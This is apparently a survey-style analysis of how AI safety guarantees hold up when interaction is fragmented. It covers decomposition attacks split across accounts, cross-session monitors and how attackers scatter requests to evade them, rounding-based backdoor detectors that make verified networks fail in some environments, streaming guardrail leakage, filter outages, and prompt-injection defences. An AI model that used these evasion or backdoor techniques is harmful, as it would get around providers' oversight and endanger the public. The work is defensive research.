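That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 36%. The real figure could be lower, since a model that refuses a request once may well refuse it again, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

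## Can harm be stopped when the pieces come from separate sessions or accounts?

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, often because honest people make them too, and combines the answers where no guard can check the result. A good enough guard on the model's answers could catch every jailbreak, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives an answer it should have refused, but a decomposition attack doesn't need any such answer. If each request comes from a new session or account, even a guard that checks whole conversations never receives two pieces together.

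### Measuring what the attacker learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that a definition of safety for this case has to measure what the attacker learns, not whether any single output is forbidden. Suppose the attacker wants the correct answer $a^*$ to a dangerous multiple-choice question $q$, and has collected a set $h$ of innocent-looking questions and replies. The leakage is

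$$p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log\frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)},$$

where $p$ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer. The logarithm measures how much that confidence has grown, and the factor in front keeps the leakage small if the attacker is still unsure. Going from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although both are ninefold increases.

In their experiments, a small model attacked a larger one protected by Llama Guard 3, using biology and chemistry questions that the guard had flagged as unsafe. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 with decomposition and 0.43 with a well-known jailbreak method. Decomposition set off the guard 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though one difference was not statistically significant.

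A provider might hope to limit the leakage from each reply and add up the limits. If one reply leaks at most $\varepsilon$ on average, Glukhov and colleagues state that $k$ replies leak at most

$$k\varepsilon + \text{a term for the dependence between replies}.$$

The dependence term can be the larger part. For example, one reply might contain a random key, and another might contain a message encrypted with that key. Neither reply reveals anything about the message on its own, so $\varepsilon$ is zero for each, but together they reveal all of it.

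The paper says that the dependence term vanishes if every reply follows deterministically from a single truth, which would leave a limit of $k\varepsilon$. I think this is wrong for the paper's measure of leakage. Suppose there are three equally likely answers, only the first is dangerous, and the model won't discuss it. The attacker asks whether the second answer is correct, and then whether the third is. Averaged over the three possibilities, each reply alone leaks 0.135 about the dangerous answer, but the two together leak 0.366, more than twice as much, because two denials leave only the dangerous answer. The limit does hold for ordinary mutual information, which measures what the attacker learns about all three answers. Correcting the mistake would strengthen the paper's main argument, since limits on single replies give even less protection than the theorem implies.

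The limits are also expensive. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that returns the model's reply with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest leakage from one reply}},\; 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the worst reply leaks 0.5 and the provider wants 20 replies to leak at most 0.1 in total. Even if leakage simply added up, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.005, so $t$ would be 1%, and 99 out of 100 honest people who asked the same question would get no reply. A provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive subjects, but honest users who ask about those subjects would still lose out. The paper proves that any mechanism that limits leakage in this way also caps what honest users can learn from a reply. The cap can be high only if they want to know something different from what the attacker wants, or if the reply makes the attacker more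 confident in a harmless answer. The guarantee also covers only $k$ replies, and an attacker who can open new accounts can get more.

### How much decomposition helps

Decomposition helps an attacker only if their own model can't do the task and the stronger model refuses to. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test that meets both conditions, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 dangerous questions and kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

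These are the shares of the biology questions that attackers answered correctly, for some of the models tested, all since superseded:

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. Comparing it with the 1.3% accuracy from asking directly overstates the improvement, because refusals count as wrong answers and an attacker could do better by guessing. The weak model scored close to random guessing without help, so guessing is the fairer baseline. Decomposition lowered accuracy on harmless questions that the strong model would answer directly, so the improvement doesn't come merely from asking more questions.

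The pieces were hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3 ranked a piece of a harmful question above a piece of a harmless one 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of single prompts. Their guard keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and evaluates them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, harmful prompts ranked above harmless ones 71% of the time, and harmful users ranked above harmless ones 86% of the time. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out of memory by asking harmless questions. Such padding still caused many more false alarms, and the method assumes that the provider can trace all the prompts to one user.

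### Two worlds that look the same

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do without that assumption. In the paper, a linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, timing or network routing. An access coalition is whoever can pool the answers to a set of requests. One coalition's requests may be spread across many linkable groups, and one group, such as the requests from a shared office account, may include requests from several coalitions. The service can observe only the groups, even though harm depends on which answers a coalition can pool.

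Suppose a service receives a request for "A" from one account and a request for "B" from another. Both accounts might belong to an attacker who will join the answers, or they might belong to two strangers who happen to send the same requests in the same order. Everything the service can observe is identical in both cases, so any rule it follows will treat the requests the same way. Answering both lets the attacker succeed, so the service can stop the attack only with a rule that would also turn away an innocent stranger.

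This argument also applies to a more intelligent guard. The guard could read the model's draft answers or internal activity, but the service computes those from the same requests, so they are also the same in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, the service needs information from another source, such as proof of who owns the accounts.

### The price of blocking blindly

A service that can't identify the attacker can still block some of the requests an attacker would need. Sun and colleagues calculate the best result a defender could achieve with unlimited computing power, a full history of requests, and exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies.

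Suppose the attacker asks for each piece once, and $c$ ordinary users ask for the same piece. The defender can't tell which of the $c+1$ requests is the attacker's. Blocking it with probability $r$ therefore means blocking $cr$ ordinary requests on average. One missing piece ruins a task, so the defender should choose the piece that the fewest ordinary users want. Let $d_h$ be that number for task $h$, let $D$ be the sum of $d_h$ over all the tasks, and let $B$ be the average number of ordinary requests that the defender is willing to block. The lowest attack success rate (ASR) that the defender can guarantee for every task is

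$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

To reach it, the defender makes one random choice for the whole campaign, either blocking the chosen piece of every task or blocking nothing.

In their balanced example, 91 tasks need 365 pieces, and one ordinary user asks for each piece. Every $d_h$ is 1, so $D = 91$. Stopping all the attacks means blocking 91 of the 365 ordinary requests, or 24.9%. If the service may block only 1% of them, $B$ is 3.65 and the attacks still succeed 96% of the time. In a larger set of 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces, $D$ is 1,998. Stopping all the attacks then means blocking 17.5% of the ordinary requests, and with a 1% cap the attacks still succeed 94% of the time.

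These percentages are shares of the ordinary requests that ask for one of the pieces, not of all traffic. If such requests made up 1% of traffic, blocking 24.9% of them would turn away about 0.25% of all ordinary requests. An operator might well accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but the refusals would keep affecting the same people, such as programmers who do legitimate security work.

### Trying again

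The formula assumes that the attacker gives up after one refusal. If attackers and ordinary users can each make up to $R$ attempts, and the service may block a share $\beta$ of ordinary requests, the limit becomes

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right).$$

In the balanced example, $d = 91/365$. With $\beta$ at 1%, the success rate is 98% for two attempts and about 99% for five.

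The service does much better if ordinary requests for a piece keep coming from the same recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones. It can then treat requests from new accounts as more suspect, and stop every attack that is tried only once while blocking about 0.8% of ordinary requests. Retries also weaken this defence. If the service can block at most 1% of ordinary requests, the attack success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

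Much of this deterioration comes from how the formula counts refusals. To stop someone who tries five times, the service has to refuse five times, and an equally persistent ordinary user also adds five refusals to the total. Sun and colleagues show that if each ordinary user who never gets an answer is counted only once, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. In the balanced example, a 1% cap on such users leaves the success rate at 96% for any number of attempts. This way of counting seems fairer to me, since an honest user is harmed mainly by not getting an answer.

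Attackers can also retry and learn from each attempt. If a task has four pieces and each request gets through half the time, an attacker who tries each piece once gets all four 6% of the time. Five independent tries per piece raise that to 88%, and the attacker can do better by learning which wordings and accounts get through. In simulations, an attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which option works best, reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted. The service can't learn in the same way, because it can't tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

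### Ninety-one tasks

To test real defences, Sun and colleagues built programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in a sandbox. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 met three conditions. Commercial models refused the task when asked directly, the attacker's local model couldn't complete it alone, and the local model could split it into requests that the protected service answered, with the combined answers passing automatic tests. Of those 262 tasks, 91 also had at least ten ordinary requests for every piece.

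Defences were allowed to block at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defence policies tested reliably stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. On new families of tasks, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all attacks succeed by the second.

Four results from the main test, which allowed one attempt, help explain the failure:

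| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads a summary of related earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| An exact record of the pieces released to everyone | 0% | 22.3% |
| An exact record for each linkable group, against an attacker using new identities | 100% | 0% |
| An oracle that knows who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

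Both exact records identify every piece perfectly, but the shared record combines pieces from unrelated people as if they were working together. Keeping separate records causes a different error, because one attacker's pieces are treated as if they came from several unrelated people. Only the oracle, which no real service could have, avoids both errors.

All the defences that used a language model as a judge used the same small one, with 2 billion parameters, so stronger judges would probably recognise more of the pieces. But the exact records show that even perfect recognition wouldn't be enough. I'd question the assumption that an attacker's requests look just like ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues enforced this by rotating which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's. A careful attacker could perhaps blend in this well, but real attackers may leave traces.

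### When the guard can connect the pieces

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply within a single conversation, because the service knows that all the answers go to the same place. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a guard for this case called TurnGate. It reads the conversation and the model's draft reply, and decides whether to release the reply. It tries to block at the closure turn,

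$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the conversation, including the draft reply, is enough to achieve the harmful goal}\}.$$

A guard should block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. Blocking earlier refuses questions that are still harmless, and blocking later is useless because the user already has the information. The guard needs to see the draft reply because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much detail the model gives. The requirement that the user never gets enough information is prefix-closed, since later replies can't undo a disclosure, so a guard that holds back each reply until it has checked it can in principle enforce it.

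Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on a dataset they built of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, with the closure turn marked in the harmful ones. They report that TurnGate detects far more attacks than earlier guards, with few unnecessary refusals, and that it also works on subjects and attack methods it wasn't trained on. But an attacker can stop one turn early and get the last piece from another account. Neither conversation then reaches a closure turn, so even a perfect TurnGate would release every reply.

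A service can connect separate sessions by searching its records. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find earlier queries that serve the same goal as the current one, even if they use different words. A guard then reads the current query together with the earlier ones this model finds. A guard based on Qwen3-8B detected 52% of the queries that belonged to harmful tasks when given one earlier query, and 74% when given five. The second figure is close to the 77% it detected when given five queries known to come from the same task.

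In a bank of 50,000 real user queries, the search's top result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. When Liao and colleagues added five similar queries from other tasks for each query they tested, this fell to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models they compared put the right task first for only 51% to 62% of harmful queries. People asking about similar things for other reasons were therefore a bigger problem than the volume of unrelated traffic.

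*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The researchers recreated 24 reported cyberattack campaigns as fragments in separate sessions. Their detectors represent each action by an AI agent as a point in a graph, and link actions that share a session, a file or a web address, or that have similar content. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 88 to 96 out of 100, while a judge that read one prompt at a time did little better than chance. The judge was certain to fail because the researchers had rewritten the fragments until they passed such a judge.

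I wouldn't expect those scores to carry over to real traffic. The malicious records came from agents running in a sandbox, while a language model invented the harmless ones, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising invented records. Even standard classifiers that weren't designed for graphs scored 88 or more, which suggests that individual actions may have differed between the two sets. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the sets may differ in ways they didn't measure. Small campaigns were also hard to find. On the smallest, the best detector's F1 score was only 6, because false alarms on harmless actions far outnumbered the few malicious actions.

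### Following traces across accounts

Attackers have already divided their work in this way. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent (cited in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

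Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does something similar automatically as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99% of requests see almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely has to run.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor detected 65.8% of distributed attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate detected 55%. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor detected 81% to 87%, compared with 75% for the standard one at a similar false-alarm rate.

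The improvement is useful, but it shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that operators can stop or review only a small fraction of harmless traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them.

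Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that using different names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to check several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt from different accounts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence.

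I don't think these results contradict those of Sun and colleagues. The monitor exploits similarities between an attacker's requests, and the theorem applies once the attacker has removed every similarity that distinguishes those requests from ordinary use. Public data don't show who pools the answers, so we don't know how many real attackers get that far.

### Making identities harder to get

A service can also try to stop attackers from obtaining many unconnected accounts. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) notes that combining evidence across sessions makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs more identities and has to make fewer requests from each. Charging a fee for new accounts would also make the attack more expensive. The tasks in Sun's study had about four pieces each, so an attacker who made five attempts at each piece, always from a new account, would need up to 20 accounts.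 At $10 per account, the attacker would pay up to $200, while an honest user would pay $10 once. This might discourage a casual attacker, but a well-funded group could easily pay it, and some honest people couldn't afford to join.

Identity checks could help more. Suppose that nine in ten of the honest people who want each piece are verified, that the service always answers verified users, and that attackers can't get verified. In the balanced example, stopping every attack then means refusing 2.5% of ordinary requests instead of 24.9%. If those refusals are capped at 1%, the attack success rate falls from 96% to 60%. These gains disappear if attackers can buy or steal verified accounts. Even perfect checks can't detect several verified people sharing their answers.

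Verification would also shut out honest users who lack accepted documents, and others may have good reasons to ask about health, politics or the law anonymously. Liao and colleagues warn that searching across sessions means keeping sensitive histories, which raises questions about consent, how long to keep them and who may read them. Sun and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove they are entitled to an account without revealing who they are. Any such scheme would still have to limit how many accounts each person can get.

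Requiring verification only for the most dangerous subjects would spare most users the process, and seems to me the most reasonable compromise. But the provider would have to know in advance which innocent-looking requests could be combined into something dangerous. It would also see only the requests sent to its own service, so an attacker could still get "A" from one company and "B" from another.

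## Does the deployed service match the system that was verified?

A proof about a neural network applies to a mathematical function, but users get their answers from a program that approximates that function on particular hardware, processes their requests alongside other people's, and releases text under settings the operator chose. Any of these differences can break a guarantee, even if no attacker splits up a request. Operators often do the splitting themselves when they divide a long sum between processors, a long prompt into chunks or an answer into packets.

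### Rounding depends on the order

Verifiers are programs that try to prove properties of a network, such as that it gives the same label to every image close to a given one. They usually reason about real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer may have to round after every addition. The result can then depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, a format that can't represent $2^{53}+1$:

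$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

In the first sum, the 1 disappears in rounding before the subtraction takes place.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used rounding errors to find misclassified images that a verifier had ruled out. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find a permitted variation that the network would only just classify correctly, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors made the network misclassify it. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search.

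These images were deliberately placed on the edge of the certified region, where an ordinary image is much less likely to be. Even so, Jia and Rinard reject fixes such as requiring a small safety margin. The later work shows that a small margin can't protect against a malicious designer, because someone who controls the network's weights can make a rounding error change its behaviour completely.

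### A network that detects where it is running

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let $D$ be the set of permitted inputs, and let $f(x) \ge 0$ mean that the network keeps the correct label. A theoretically sound verifier proves

$$\forall x \in D:\; f(x) \ge 0.$$

The deployed network may return any of several values, depending on the order of its additions. Let $R_E(x)$ be the set of values possible in environment $E$, meaning the hardware, software and settings. The users of the network need a stronger statement:

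$$\forall x \in D,\; \forall z \in R_E(x):\; z \ge 0.$$

Many verifiers calculate a lower and an upper bound for each sum and round the bounds outwards. These bounds contain the exact answer, but the deployed system can return a result outside them if it adds the terms in a different order. For example, a verifier that calculates $1 + 1 + 2^{53} - 2^{53}$ from left to right in double precision gets 2 for both bounds, because every step is exact. If the hardware instead starts with $2^{53}$ and adds the ones separately before subtracting, rounding removes each one and the result is 0.

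The researchers built detectors from longer sums like this and planted them in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A detector has no effect when its sum comes out as expected, and the network labels 98.11% of test images correctly. When the sum comes out differently, the detector switches the network to wrong answers and accuracy falls to 0.11%. These are the results for one detector, with two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux):

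| Software and processor | Accuracy with one image at a time | Accuracy with ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing the number of images processed together was alone enough to switch the network between almost always right and almost always wrong.

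All ten verifier set-ups tested caught this detector. Six missed a harder one, which was active in only one of the eight environments. All ten missed the hardest, but none of the eight environments triggered it, so its practical importance is less clear. The simplest detector was the most worrying. It responded to numerical precision and got past every verifier that used a different precision from the deployed network. An operator who verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then runs it in 32-bit could have this problem.

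The attacker must control the network's weights, so the attack mainly threatens operators who accept a network from someone else because it has passed verification. The tests used a small image classifier, which is very different from a language model, but they show that rounding can cause large errors.

A verifier could try to cover every order, but ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can find the worst one in general. Fixing the order is much easier. They prove that the usual bounds are valid if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. Jia and Rinard instead suggest using quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.

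### Other people's requests

A fixed order is hard to maintain in a busy language-model service. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, often divide up a sum differently for different batch sizes.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that results vary mostly because the server processes each request in a batch with others, and the batch changes. A popular alternative explanation is that a GPU does many calculations in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) is among the works that connect the variation with parallel computation on GPUs. But a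 GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the whole server would also give identical results if the batches were identical. The service appears random to users because they can't control what else is in the batch.

Splitting a long prompt has a similar effect. Servers often process a prompt in chunks and store the results for earlier chunks while working on later ones. Suppose a kernel adds contributions from 128 tokens in blocks of 32. If the tokens all arrive together, it uses four blocks. If 80 are already in storage and 48 are new, some kernels handle the two groups separately, with three blocks for the first and two for the second. The prompt is the same, but the kernel adds the contributions in a different order.

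To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With kernels that keep the same order of calculation for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these batch-invariant kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

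Batch-invariant kernels don't make results identical across different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that successive generations of Nvidia chips round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the company hasn't officially documented. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network, have another source of variation. *DiFR* (2025) points out that each part has limited capacity, so which parts process one user's token can depend on what other users have sent.

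The problem also keeps coming back as developers write new kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) studies kernels written by language models and gives an example in which the batch size determines how the code divides a sum. The paper proposes batch invariance as a condition for accepting such code, and says it is the first to do so.

### Can a batch change a refusal?

Changes in batch conditions could also turn a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this on three small models at temperature 0. Changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of an automatic scorer's verdicts on safety questions and 0.14% of its verdicts on capability questions. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example where a model had refused in different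 words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one in 600.

The answers did not change in a consistent direction. Across 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. In a smaller experiment that varied which other requests were present, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance, but Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

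The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a test of 55 prompts that had already seemed sensitive to batching. The verdict changed on 22 of them with standard kernels and on none with batch-invariant kernels, where every answer was also identical word for word. This is convincing for the three small models and one type of GPU tested, but larger models may behave differently.

One change in 600 matters more for a guard that is supposed to give the same text the same verdict every time than for a chatbot, which chooses its words at random anyway. The proof of erase-and-check relies on the filter flagging the harmful prompt $P$ whenever a deletion restores it. If $P$ scores just above the filter's threshold when tested alone and just below it in a busy batch, erase-and-check can restore $P$ and still let it through. The certified percentage would probably change very little, but the operator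 would no longer have a proof for each individual prompt. Batch-invariant kernels would restore that proof on a fixed set-up, as would treating the filter as random and certifying its failure rate. Moon and Varshney's containment proof avoids the problem because it holds whatever action the model emits.

### What the guard checks before the user sees it

The choice of streaming mode can matter much more than rounding. The documentation for four widely available products describes a safer mode and a faster one: AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Microsoft's *Content filtering* (as of October 2024), OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

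| Product | Default mode | Faster mode | Size of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Checks each part of the response before showing it | Shows each chunk at once and checks in the background | One or more chunks |
| Azure OpenAI | Checks each part before showing it | Shows each token at once and checks in the background | One buffer of text by default |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Checks the whole response before showing any of it | Shows text while the output checks run | The whole response by default |
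| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Checks the whole response before showing any of it | Shows each chunk, then checks it | 200 tokens, plus 50 earlier ones for context |

Test results on complete responses therefore apply fairly well to the default modes of the OpenAI and NVIDIA products. In the default modes of the Amazon and Microsoft products, the guard judges unfinished responses, so an operator would need to measure its accuracy on those. In the faster modes, even a perfectly accurate guard can let harmful text reach the user.

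AWS warns that its faster mode can't mask sensitive information. A guard can't hide a phone number that the user has already received. For AI agents built on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about 12 tokens. Customers can increase the interval to reduce the number of checks.

Microsoft initially said in Zarfati (2023), *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, that customers would have to apply to use the faster mode, because delayed checks could let through harmful text that the default mode would have blocked. The 2024 documentation still limited the mode to approved customers. It also described the input filter as checking the user's latest message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which makes the filter a stateless guard.

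In NVIDIA's toolkit, streaming with output checks is off by default, and a developer who tries to stream without enabling it gets an error message. This is a sensible precaution, but once the feature is on, the toolkit shows each chunk before checking it unless the developer changes another setting. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post that recommends streaming for customer-support agents, claims that checking by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content". That is false for the configuration in the same post, which shows text before checking it. Earlier, the post warns that the user may already have received objectionable text when a check fails.

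By the rule for overlapping windows, the 50 tokens of context guarantee that a passage appears whole in some check only if it is at most 51 tokens long, or about 40 English words. A 100-token passage appears whole from about 75% of starting positions, and from the others the guard receives it only in two parts. NVIDIA acknowledges that smaller chunks risk missing violations that cross a boundary. Its suggested low-latency settings, with 50 new tokens and 20 of context, guarantee whole coverage only for passages of up to 21 tokens.

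### How much text gets out

If a service shows text as the model generates it, the amount users see during a check is the model's speed multiplied by the length of the check. At 80 tokens per second, users see 40 tokens during a half-second check, or about 30 words, which is enough to include a dangerous dose or a password.

The service may also wait for a chunk to fill up before it starts the check. If a chunk has $c$ tokens, the model writes $r$ tokens per second and a check takes $d$ seconds, the user can receive up to

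$$c + r\,d$$

tokens between the start of a harmful passage and the point where the guard stops the response. With $c = 200$, $r = 80$ and $d = 0.5$, this is 240 tokens. The worst case is a harmful passage that begins at the start of a chunk. If it begins in the middle, about 140 tokens get out.

These figures assume that the service keeps sending text during the check. According to NVIDIA's configuration guide, the next chunk waits until the check has finished, which would reduce the maximum to 200 tokens. Most of the exposure would then come from chunk size, and a faster guard would not reduce that part. Smaller chunks would help, but they would give the guard less text to judge and more opportunities for false alarms.

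In the faster mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal from its filter within about 1,000 characters of the harmful content. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or just over three seconds of text at the same speed. The guarantee covers the signal's timing, but the filter still has to recognise the content as harmful. If it needs two chunks to do so, more text reaches the user.

Check times also vary. A service whose checks average half a second might occasionally take five seconds, and it would then release 400 tokens before the check finished. An operator who wants to limit exposure should therefore base the calculation on the slowest checks, not the average.

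The alternative is to hold the text back. With 200-token chunks, the user would wait 2.5 seconds for the first chunk to fill and another half-second for the check. If checking then overlaps with writing, as in SentGuard, the whole response finishes only about half a second late. Chunks of 50 tokens would reduce the initial wait to 1.1 seconds, and single sentences would reduce it further. For a person reading an answer, this delay seems minor. Holding the text back is even more important when a program acts on it immediately, because removing words from a screen won't undo a payment the program has already made.

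OpenAI recommends its faster mode only for low-risk applications where delay matters, and Microsoft advises developers who use its version to hide or redact text after a late warning. Redaction is useful, but users may already have read the text or saved a copy.

### When the guard is unavailable

Holding text back doesn't help if the service then releases it unchecked. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, a request to Azure OpenAI still completes if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response then includes an error message, so an application can detect that the text wasn't filtered, but only if its developer has programmed it to check for the message.

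This affects any certificate for the filter. Suppose a filter misses at most 1% of harmful responses, but doesn't run on 0.5% of requests. The share of harmful responses that get through could then be as high as

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5\%.$$

A small outage rate increases the limit by half. The calculation also assumes that outages are unrelated to the requests. If longer or more complicated responses are more likely to time out, and harmful responses tend to be longer, the true figure could be higher.

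An operator can avoid this by withholding every response that lacks a completed check. The service would then sometimes be unavailable to honest users. Withholding responses is probably the right choice where a single failure could be catastrophic, but the operator of a writing assistant might reasonably prefer to risk an unfiltered answer.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Streaming can also weaken confidentiality. Web services encrypt their traffic, which stops someone watching the network from reading an answer but normally leaves the size and timing of each packet visible. SSH's designers faced the same limitation.

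A service might send the warning "Taking ten tablets would be fatal." If it sends the warning in one packet, an observer learns only that the message is about 34 characters long. If it sends each word separately, the observer can estimate the word lengths as 6, 3, 7, 5, 2 and 5 letters. Many sentences share that pattern, but the pattern of an answer several hundred words long is much more distinctive. The pauses between packets provide further evidence.

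In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published an attack of this kind called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of encrypted packets from 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers could reliably identify conversations about a chosen sensitive topic, though they didn't recover the text.

Anyone monitoring a large network would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms for every conversation on the topic. The researchers estimated that, for many of the models, a strict enough threshold would avoid false alarms even at this ratio, but would miss most conversations on the topic. Detection would still be serious for the people identified, for example if a government were looking for dissidents.

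The researchers tested three countermeasures: adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to their streamed responses.

Random padding hides the length of individual words better than the length of a whole answer. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 characters to each of 1,000 packets. An observer can no longer tell a three-letter word from a seven-letter one. But the padding adds up to about 7,500 characters, give or take 150, and the observer can subtract that from the total number of characters sent to estimate the answer's length.

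Buffering text for a guard may also add some privacy. A service that releases a 1,000-token answer in chunks of 200 can send five large packets instead of 1,000 small ones, which hides most of the word lengths and pauses. Sending packets of equal size at regular intervals could hide the remaining differences, but this would use more data, and an observer could still see when the answer ended unless the service kept sending empty packets afterwards.

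## Which designs keep their guarantee when interaction is broken up?

Guards that judge what a text means tend to fail when they get only part of it. Designers can avoid this problem with guarantees about what an AI agent does with data, whatever the text means. The best-developed designs of this kind defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page.

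### Keeping instructions and data apart

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains that a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads the emails or web pages the program fetches. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads those and extracts what the program needs, such as a client's name. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the operator's policy.

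A hidden instruction can therefore corrupt a value, such as the address on an invoice, but it can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The policy check is meant to catch the corrupted value.

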